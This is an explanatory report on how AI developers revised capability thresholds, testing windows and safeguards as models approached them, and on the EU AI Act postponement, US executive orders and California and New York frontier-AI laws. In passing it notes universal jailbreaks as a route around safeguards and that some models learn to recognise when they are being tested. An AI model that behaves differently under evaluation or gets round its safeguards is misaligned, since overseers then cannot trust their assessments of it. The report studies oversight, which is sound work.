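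A deadline for publishing a document does little to specify what the document must contain. Elon Musk's company xAI released eight pages marked as a draft, which met the wording of its deadline at most. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the draft applied only to future models not yet in development, so it placed no limits on anything xAI was selling or building.

But xAI also promised in the draft to publish a revised version within three months, which gave outsiders a second date to check. When that date passed in May 2025 with no new version, the Midas Project noticed and the press reported it. xAI published the finished framework on August 20, 2025, six weeks after releasing its next major model, Grok 4.

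## How have capability thresholds changed as AI models approached them?

AI developers have repeatedly changed their capability thresholds, or the safeguards attached to them, as their models approached the thresholds. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, and most of the important changes made the policy easier to comply with, though there were good reasons for some of them. The clearest exception came in November 2026, when Anthropic declared, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed, that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also changed their thresholds, and some of OpenAI's testers have complained that they get days for work that used to take months.

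### Two ways through the gate

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Nobody can test that directly, so developers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or trials that compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. Anthropic then judges from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. If so, the model needs stronger safeguards before release, mainly filters on its answers and protection against theft.

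A company can clear a model for release either by building the safeguards or by concluding that the model doesn't need them. A fixed launch date can influence every step of the process.

- **Testing.** Drawing out a model's full abilities takes time, because testers have to try different prompts, tools and extra training. In a weapons program, a skipped test leaves the system unproven. In AI, a skipped test can leave the model looking harmless.
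- **Judgment.** Results are often ambiguous, and the people who interpret them work for the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a risk assessment and on any release plans that depend on it.
- **Safeguards.** The company can narrow the list of attackers that its safeguards have to stop.
- **Release.** The company can relax its requirements because a rival has weaker ones. It can also put the model to work internally, where its own staff may use it for months before any release.

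### The safety levels that Anthropic never defined

Anthropic modeled its first policy, in September 2023, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a degree of danger with a set of protections. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 but promised to write the tests for that level before it had any ASL-3 models. The order mattered because a company that writes a test well in advance doesn't yet know which result it will want.

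Anthropic dropped this promise on March 31, 2025, less than eight weeks before it released its first ASL-3 model. It explained that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update added a threshold above ASL-3, for models that could help moderately resourced states build weapons. But as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 protections before dropping them in 2026.

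Anthropic had already loosened some of its testing rules in October 2024, for better reasons. Its first policy required a full round of tests at least every three months. The company found that this made teams focus on testing often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods, so it extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic also gave up a numerical safety margin. Under the first policy, tests had to leave room for a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic concluded that the science of testing was too immature to support such an exact buffer and replaced it with an "informal estimate" of how further progress would affect the model. This removed the false precision but gives outsiders much less to check. Anthropic also stopped using tests fixed in advance and instead had to make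 a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. That standard is stricter in principle, but the company itself decides whether its case is good enough.

### The week before ASL-3

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Previously, the only insiders excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

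Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any question, than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The argument is partly convincing, but a single thief could give everyone an unguarded copy by publishing the model. The reasoning also didn't rely on anything learned that May, so Anthropic could have made the same case a year earlier, when no release depended on it.

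Anthropic was more cautious in deciding to apply ASL-3 at all. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold. It had ruled this out for earlier models but said it could no longer do so, and it turned on the protections as a precaution. Within about a week, the company had made the security standard easier to meet and applied it sooner than a strict reading of its policy required.

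A safeguard may not keep working after it is turned on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters had contained a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's notes on the company's report. Anthropic had to revise its earlier risk rating upward.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that wording in February 2026. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but the new version moved the most demanding security standard, protection against theft by capable states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

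Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. It also argued that it had been less willing to declare a threshold reached because doing so would trigger very burdensome requirements. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

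The old promise was weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version contained a much broader exception that applied if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely even before the rewrite.

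They still saw a drawback in removing the promise. Because a pause would have been a sacrifice, it would have been a believable signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and it might have pushed governments to act. They also argued that if the problem is competition between companies, Anthropic should press harder for regulation that binds all of them. And they thought it could have kept some unconditional commitments, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. On balance, though, they preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would probably break or explain away.

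Anthropic replaced the promise with two narrower ones. It will delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company.

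### The moving threshold for AI research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI speeding up AI development more than any other. The threshold is meant to mark the point at which this speedup is so large that every other danger could arrive faster than people can prepare for it.

| In effect from | What would count as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
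| March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
| February 2026 | AI can compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |

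The February 2026 merger removed the lower of the two thresholds, which models would probably have reached first. Under the old policy, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The merged threshold did not require one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and judged the company's best model to be far from full automation. But models were already scoring so well on the company's tests that the tests could no longer tell them apart, so the company relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and the argument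 didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The deleted threshold might have caught that intermediate stage.

In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. It would not count the threshold as reached if human researchers slowed down because new ideas were harder to find, and AI tools made up the difference so that overall progress stayed steady. This holds even though AI would then be responsible for much of the progress. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

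Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of growth into one. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, methods have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in that year, instead of three times.

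Researchers would have to work far more than twice as fast to achieve this. Cotra (2026) estimates roughly ten times as fast in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She assumes better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast, and that discovering them depends equally on researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If only labor speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times, plus a little more because the easy ideas run out sooner. Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

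### November 2026

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed the two thresholds the company had revised since February, one for AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR was able to read, gave more detail. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

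Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, from August 12 to October 29. Most of the METR team concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main benchmark measure gave 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up in October.

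The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. An exact threshold still gives a company a number to stay under, and if the central estimate is slightly below that number, the company can make a technically defensible claim that it hasn't reached the threshold yet.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check.

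Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It amended its securities filing at the start of November, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the amendment added text on AI safety. According to Cotra, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5, and five days later Anthropic amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current models.

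Anthropic says it declared early that the threshold had been reached, although developers usually have an incentive not to. The policy allowed this because its definition of the threshold covers a speed-up that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

METR's findings make it less certain that Anthropic's declaration was early. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, read the public report as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by October. However, Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.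 METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and if part of that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, the later acceleration looks larger than it should. The declaration may have been early, on time or several months late, and most of the evidence that would settle the question is secret.

The declaration also had lighter consequences than it once would have. Reaching the threshold doesn't stop Anthropic from training or releasing anything. It commits the company to pursue safety goals it had mostly already announced and, if it heavily redacts a risk report on such models, to get that report reviewed externally. This equally supports Anthropic's argument that lighter consequences make a company more willing to admit what its models can do and critics' fear that such a threshold would no longer hold anything back. Securities law may also have encouraged the declaration, since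 a company selling shares can be sued for understating a serious risk.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated the risk from models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower in every area after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if its risk was high or lower.

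In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four ratings in its Preparedness Framework with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it could handle that risk better through usage rules and misuse investigations. Since 2024 several of its models had been rated medium for persuasion, one step below the rating that would have blocked release. The reason may be sound, because persuasion is hard to measure and causes harm gradually, but the change removed a limit that OpenAI's models were approaching.

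The new framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, in which extra training might bring out a hidden ability, unless it planned to release the weights. OpenAI had left this change out of its summary.

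OpenAI has also erred on the side of caution. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, without definitive evidence that it had. It did the same for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of violating its framework by omitting safeguards against the model acting on its own harmful aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI interpreted its own rule while it wanted to release the model.

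Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could become dangerous. Its most useful feature is an alert threshold that a model should reach before the critical level, which gives the company time to prepare if it acts on the warning. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

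In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. But earlier that year, it had written that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have left themselves room to do less if a competitor does.

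### Days instead of months

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model. Testers had about six months for GPT-4 two years earlier, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also wrote that it had relatively little time. OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

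Automation can shorten routine tests, but the GPT-4 example suggests it is less clear that it can replace people looking for abilities nobody has thought to test for. However, most of these accounts come from anonymous staff and testers, and GPT-4 may have been held unusually long before release for reasons unrelated to safety.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it, and called the early release experimental. If a company can postpone the safety document by calling a public release experimental, the document is not a requirement for release.

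By 2026, a longer testing period alone would not have been enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Test designers have to keep up with the models, and some models learn to recognize when they are being tested.

Outside reviewers have sometimes had more time when their work wasn't tied to a launch date. METR had eleven weeks at Anthropic, far more than the o3 testers had. But METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask for or get access to the unreleased models. No release depended on its conclusions, and Anthropic's staff were already using some of the models it assessed.

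Anthropic has separated its own risk reports from releases too. It publishes one every three to six months, and since July 2026 each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made that change so that its staff would not have to add new developments at short notice, which should make the reports more careful. But a report can now be a month out of date when it appears, while the company's models are improving unusually fast.

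### Telling a justified change from a convenient one

Thresholds written in 2023 were guesses about models that didn't exist yet, so developers were bound to revise some of them. Four questions help to tell whether a revision corrects a bad guess or lets the developer avoid a commitment.

1. *Timing.* Did the company change the rule well before any model came near it, or when a model was about to reach it?
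2. *Reason.* Did the company learn something new, and would the reason still be convincing if no release were waiting?
3. *Direction.* Does the change make the company's position easier or harder? A change that costs the company something needs less suspicion.
4. *Approval.* Did anyone who doesn't benefit from the release have to agree?

The last question has similar answers almost everywhere. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent but can't veto a change. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also decide internally. The changes differ more on the other three questions.

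| Change | Timing | Direction | Stated reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three (October 2024) | Seven months before its first ASL-3 model | Easier | Frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones | Probably justified |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests (March 2025) | Less than eight weeks before that model | Easier | Abilities don't fall into neat levels | Mostly convenient |
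| OpenAI removes persuasion (April 2025) | Models one step below the limit | Easier | Other rules handle it better | Unclear |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 (May 2025) | Eight days before that model | Easier | Jailbreaks are a likelier route than theft | Mostly convenient |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation (September 2025) | No release known to depend on it | Harder | A new kind of risk | Justified |
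| Anthropic stops counting steady progress (July 2026) | A week before the date its August report covered | Easier in one case | The target is runaway acceleration | Mixed |

The insiders that Anthropic excluded may have posed little danger at ASL-3, so the change could be right even though it was convenient. But a reader who sees only the new rule can't tell whether the company changed it because it had reassessed the danger or because of the deadline.

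In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to modify a threshold, or otherwise ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would rather the company honor it anyway. A company that thinks its rule is mistaken could still apply that rule to the current model, or record a waiver with its reasons, and apply the new wording only to the next model.

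## What happens when AI safety deadlines are written into law and government orders?

A government can put an AI safety deadline into law without making sure that anyone can meet it. The European Union set a date for its strictest AI rules, but the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and it postponed the rules days before they were due to apply. In the United States, the White House reported that agencies had finished more than 100 AI tasks on schedule, but some of the work was still in draft, and the next president revoked the order behind it. California now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but mostly lets the developers decide how strict the frameworks are.

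### The standards that came late

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or policing, or because it is part of a product that already has EU safety rules, such as a medical device. Companies that sell these systems must assess the risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act originally applied these rules from August 2, 2026 to systems classified by use, and from a year later to those in regulated products.

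Much of this is too general to follow directly, so the Act relies on *harmonised standards*, technical documents that turn each requirement into specific procedures. A company that follows them gets a "presumption of conformity", so regulators start by assuming it has obeyed the law. The Act doesn't require companies to use the standards, but a company that doesn't use them has to guess what regulators will accept.

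In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies to deliver standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, *AI Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* that by late 2025 the drafting committee was indicating the full set might not be ready before December 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the committee is still working on the rest.

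National governments were also late, and many had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules or the bodies that would inspect products. Companies still faced their original deadline, even though public bodies had missed most of theirs.

### A start date that would wait for a decision

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules until companies had the tools to comply with them. Once the Commission issued a decision confirming that these tools were available, the rules would begin six months later for the listed uses and twelve months later for regulated products. If no decision came, they would begin on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

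If the Commission had issued its decision on January 15, 2027, the rules for hiring software would have started on July 15, 2027, and those for medical devices on January 15, 2028. A decision after June 2, 2027 would not have changed the start date for hiring software, because the latest allowed date would have come first.

This was a rare attempt to write an evidence-driven gate into AI law, though it required evidence only that the rulemakers had done their work, not that any AI system was safe. The criteria for passing the gate were also loose. The proposal stated that the tools "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, but not which were essential. The Commission could perhaps have decided that its own guidelines were enough.

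The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) noted that some of those consulted disagreed. The Commission did estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, giving a wide range rather than a falsely precise figure.

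### Who wanted a trigger and who wanted a date

Groups worried about small companies made most of the case for the trigger. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, argued that its members must be able to rely on standards and official guidance before the rules apply. A firm with ten employees usually can't pay lawyers to interpret a vague requirement, as a large company can. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU lawmakers on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, also supported tying the dates to the standards. Two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, supported the idea too and asked for a full year between the standards and the rules.

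Larger technology companies preferred fixed dates. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the trigger a "complex and arbitrary mechanism" in its *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and complained that six months' notice was too short. The German industry federation BDI also asked for a fixed postponement instead of a "dual mechanism". They have a good practical point, because a company has to budget for compliance, hire people and book outside inspectors, which is hard when the start date depends on a decision that may come next month or not at all.

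But the fixed dates CCIA Europe asked for, December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, were the latest that the Commission's plan allowed. Under the trigger, the rules could have started earlier. Companies that wanted certainty therefore also stood to get the longest possible delay.

Some governments also made the argument about certainty. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' comments, Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty, and Denmark agreed with setting definitive deadlines. Denmark also asked for the relevant guidance at least six months before the rules applied, which would have preserved part of the trigger's purpose.

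According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asked whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty and worried about how any delay would affect people's rights. The consumer organization BEUC also objected to the delay. Choosing between a trigger and a later date would not address these critics' concern, because people would go without the protections in the meantime either way.

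### The dates that Parliament and the Council chose

The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both dropped the trigger. Parliament approved its position by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026. Its press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gave "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason for fixed dates. The final law made the Commission's outer limits the only dates.

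| Rules for | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | 6 months after a decision, or December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after a decision, or August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |

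The last row shows how bargaining can set such dates. The Commission offered generative AI companies six extra months to label their output, CCIA Europe asked for twelve, and Parliament offered three. The companies got four. Bargaining is a normal way to make law, but it doesn't produce an estimate of how long the engineering takes.

The negotiators also had a deadline, because the high-risk rules would have started on the old date if they had failed to agree. The new law was published on July 24, "at the very last minute" according to the law firm Garrigues, and took effect on July 27, six days before the old date. Companies that had gambled on a delay had guessed right, while those that had prepared for August had spent money early, which could make the next date less believable.

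In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers gave the same reasons for the delay as the Commission had, mainly that the standards and national authorities were late. They wrote that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but they set no general deadline and only a few specific ones. For example, by September 2, 2027, three months before the first rules apply, the Commission must publish guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale. Denmark had wanted this guidance six months before the rules apply. If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them unless the EU passes another law.

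The trigger might not have brought the rules forward by much. Only one standard had been published by October 2026, and the rules for the listed uses would have applied earlier only if the Commission had the others, or a reason to proceed without them, before June 2027. Still, finishing the standards early would have brought the rules forward under the trigger, and it no longer will.

The new law also lets a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the start date generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For example, if a firm first sells a tool for ranking job applicants to a private employer on December 1, 2027, it can keep selling that version, while a competitor that launches two days later has to comply in full. The exemption spares companies from redesigning old products,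 but it also rewards them for launching just before the deadline and avoiding significant changes afterwards.

Under the original Act, a company could decide that a system on the high-risk list was exempt because it did only a narrow or preparatory task, but it still had to register the system in a public database. The Commission had also proposed removing this duty, which would have made evasion harder to see. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that removing it would encourage companies to claim exemptions they weren't entitled to. Parliament and the Council both restored a simplified form of registration in their negotiating positions.

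Some critics of the outcome did not think the delay was too long. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act regulates too much and that the revision was mostly cosmetic, so Brussels had only "bought (itself) more time". If she is right that the requirements are excessive, companies will be no happier with them in December 2027.

### The code of practice

The EU handled another late document differently. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, were due to start on August 2, 2025. The Act called for a code of practice by May 2 to explain how companies could fulfil them. The Commission published the code on July 10, ten weeks late, and the duties still began on schedule 23 days later.

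This time the EU kept the start date but delayed enforcement, so missing the date carried little risk for the first year. The Commission's AI Office could not fine these companies until August 2, 2026, and it said that during the first year it would not treat signatories as having broken the code if they had not yet carried out all of it. Companies with models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

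Most of the leading Western developers signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers the most capable models and has its own deadlines:

- A signatory must settle on a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model is in this class, and at least two weeks before releasing it.
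- It must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it hands over an interim report first.

These deadlines are tied to each model rather than to calendar dates, which suits a field where nobody knows in 2025 what a company will release in 2027. They also fall before or around the release, when a bad report could still make someone hesitate. But the full documents go to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's filing was thorough.

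The code is still voluntary. The European Parliamentary Research Service points out that the code, unlike a harmonised standard, doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity, and that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Companies can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the underlying law, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine companies that break that law.

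### "Completed on schedule"

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, may contain the largest set of dated AI tasks any government has issued. Researchers at Stanford University counted 150 requirements for federal agencies, with most of the dated ones due within a year. The White House reported that agencies had completed every 90-day task, then every 180-day and 270-day task. On the order's first anniversary, it said they had finished all the year's tasks on schedule, "more than one hundred in all".

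Most government schedules slip, so a perfect record on that many tasks across dozens of agencies warrants some skepticism. Part of the record does hold up. GAO examined 13 requirements on management and staffing that were due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had 150 days to issue rules on how agencies use AI, and it issued them on day 150.

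Other tasks were harder for outsiders to confirm. After 90 days, the Stanford researchers still could not verify everything on the White House's list, because agencies had not published all of the results. Agencies sometimes had a good reason to withhold them. One task was to make companies report on their most powerful models and the results of their safety tests, and those reports contained trade secrets and possibly dangerous details. But the public then had to take the administration's word for one of the order's most important provisions. The researchers did find more public information than there had been for earlier AI orders, though those had set a low standard. In 2022, Stanford researchers had been able to verify fewer than 40 percent of the requirements they examined in previous federal AI orders and legislation.

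The larger problem is that drafts and proposals counted as complete. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to establish guidelines for developers of powerful models. On the last day, its AI Safety Institute released draft guidance on preventing the misuse of such models and invited public comment. It published a second draft in January 2025 but had no final version when the order ended. The order also told the department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report when foreign customers train large models. The department did so in January 2024 but had not made the rule final a year later.

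Neither case involved deceit. The order called for a proposed rule, and careful agencies publish draft guidance for comment. But a draft that meets the deadline is worth less than a finished document, and the White House counted them the same way, much as the Navy had credited frigate documents when they were submitted. A more useful count would have separated the tasks that changed what somebody had to do from those that produced a report, a plan or a draft.

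President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A new president can revoke an executive order that quickly, which may have given Biden's officials a reason to want results within a year. Work still in draft had no protection against this.

### The agencies' deadline of December 2024

OMB's March 2024 rules came closer to making the use of an AI system depend on safety checks. They covered AI that could affect people's safety or rights, such as software that helps diagnose veterans or identify suspects. By December 1, 2024, an agency had to carry out minimum practices for each such system, including an impact assessment, a realistic test, an independent evaluation and continued monitoring. If it could not, it had to stop using the system.

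Agencies had two legitimate ways around this. An agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year for a particular use, explaining why it needed one and how it would manage the risk in the meantime. Or its chief AI officer could waive a practice that would make things less safe overall or unacceptably impede critical work. The agency had to report each waiver to OMB and release a public summary.

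OMB granted roughly 200 extensions, covering more than half of the uses that agencies had classed as affecting safety or rights. A generous reading is that the agencies were honest, since they could easily have declared an old system compliant after a hurried assessment. The Army officers who reported training that never happened had no comparable way to ask for more time. But when most of the systems subject to a deadline need an extension, either the date was unrealistic or the agencies started late, and granting an extra year doesn't show which.

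The memo stayed in effect after Biden's order ended because it was also based on laws passed by Congress, but Trump told OMB to revise it within 60 days. OMB replaced it on April 3, 2025, ten days after that deadline. The longest extensions still had eight months left, so nobody found out whether the extra year would have been enough.

The new memo kept much of the structure. It uses the term "high-impact" AI and still requires testing, impact assessments and monitoring. Agencies must still stop using systems that fall short, unless a chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memo dropped a separate requirement to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It also gave agencies another 365 days, until April 3, 2026, so a system that was supposed to meet the minimum practices by December 2024 had 16 more months to meet a somewhat shorter list.

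### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using an enormous amount of computing power. Each must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. The Seoul commitments had called for a similar document, but a company that ignored them faced only bad publicity. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

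The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released, summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risks. A three-week gap like the one between the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its safety document would now probably be illegal, and calling the release experimental might not change that. The developer has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

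SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe, among other things, how the company defines its capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for that protection. No official has to approve the framework, and a company can sell a model however worrying its report is, as long as the report is public and not misleading.

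The law also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex therefore alleged that the company had broken state law, and OpenAI's reply that the wording was ambiguous was a legal defense as well as a public explanation.

That dispute is an early indication of the limits of reviewing these filings. An outsider can compare a framework with a model report and spot a possible contradiction, but only the attorney general can sue over it. And if ambiguous wording is a good defense, a company's lawyers have good reason to write more of it and to promise less.

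Companies can also limit what the law covers by choosing which promises go in the legal document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for California that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. This is a reasonable way to keep experimenting with stricter rules without risking a fine each time, but readers who want to know which promises Anthropic can be punished for breaking have to look in the compliance framework.

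New York legislators originally wanted to go further. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Compliance would have depended on the safety of the model itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought most of the law into line with California's.

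The law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies and publish annual reports. Opponents of the original prohibition had a serious argument, since there is no agreed way to measure an "unreasonable" risk from a new model, and a company could learn only in court that it had guessed wrong. But without the prohibition, New York, like California, mainly enforces whatever safety policy a developer has chosen to write.

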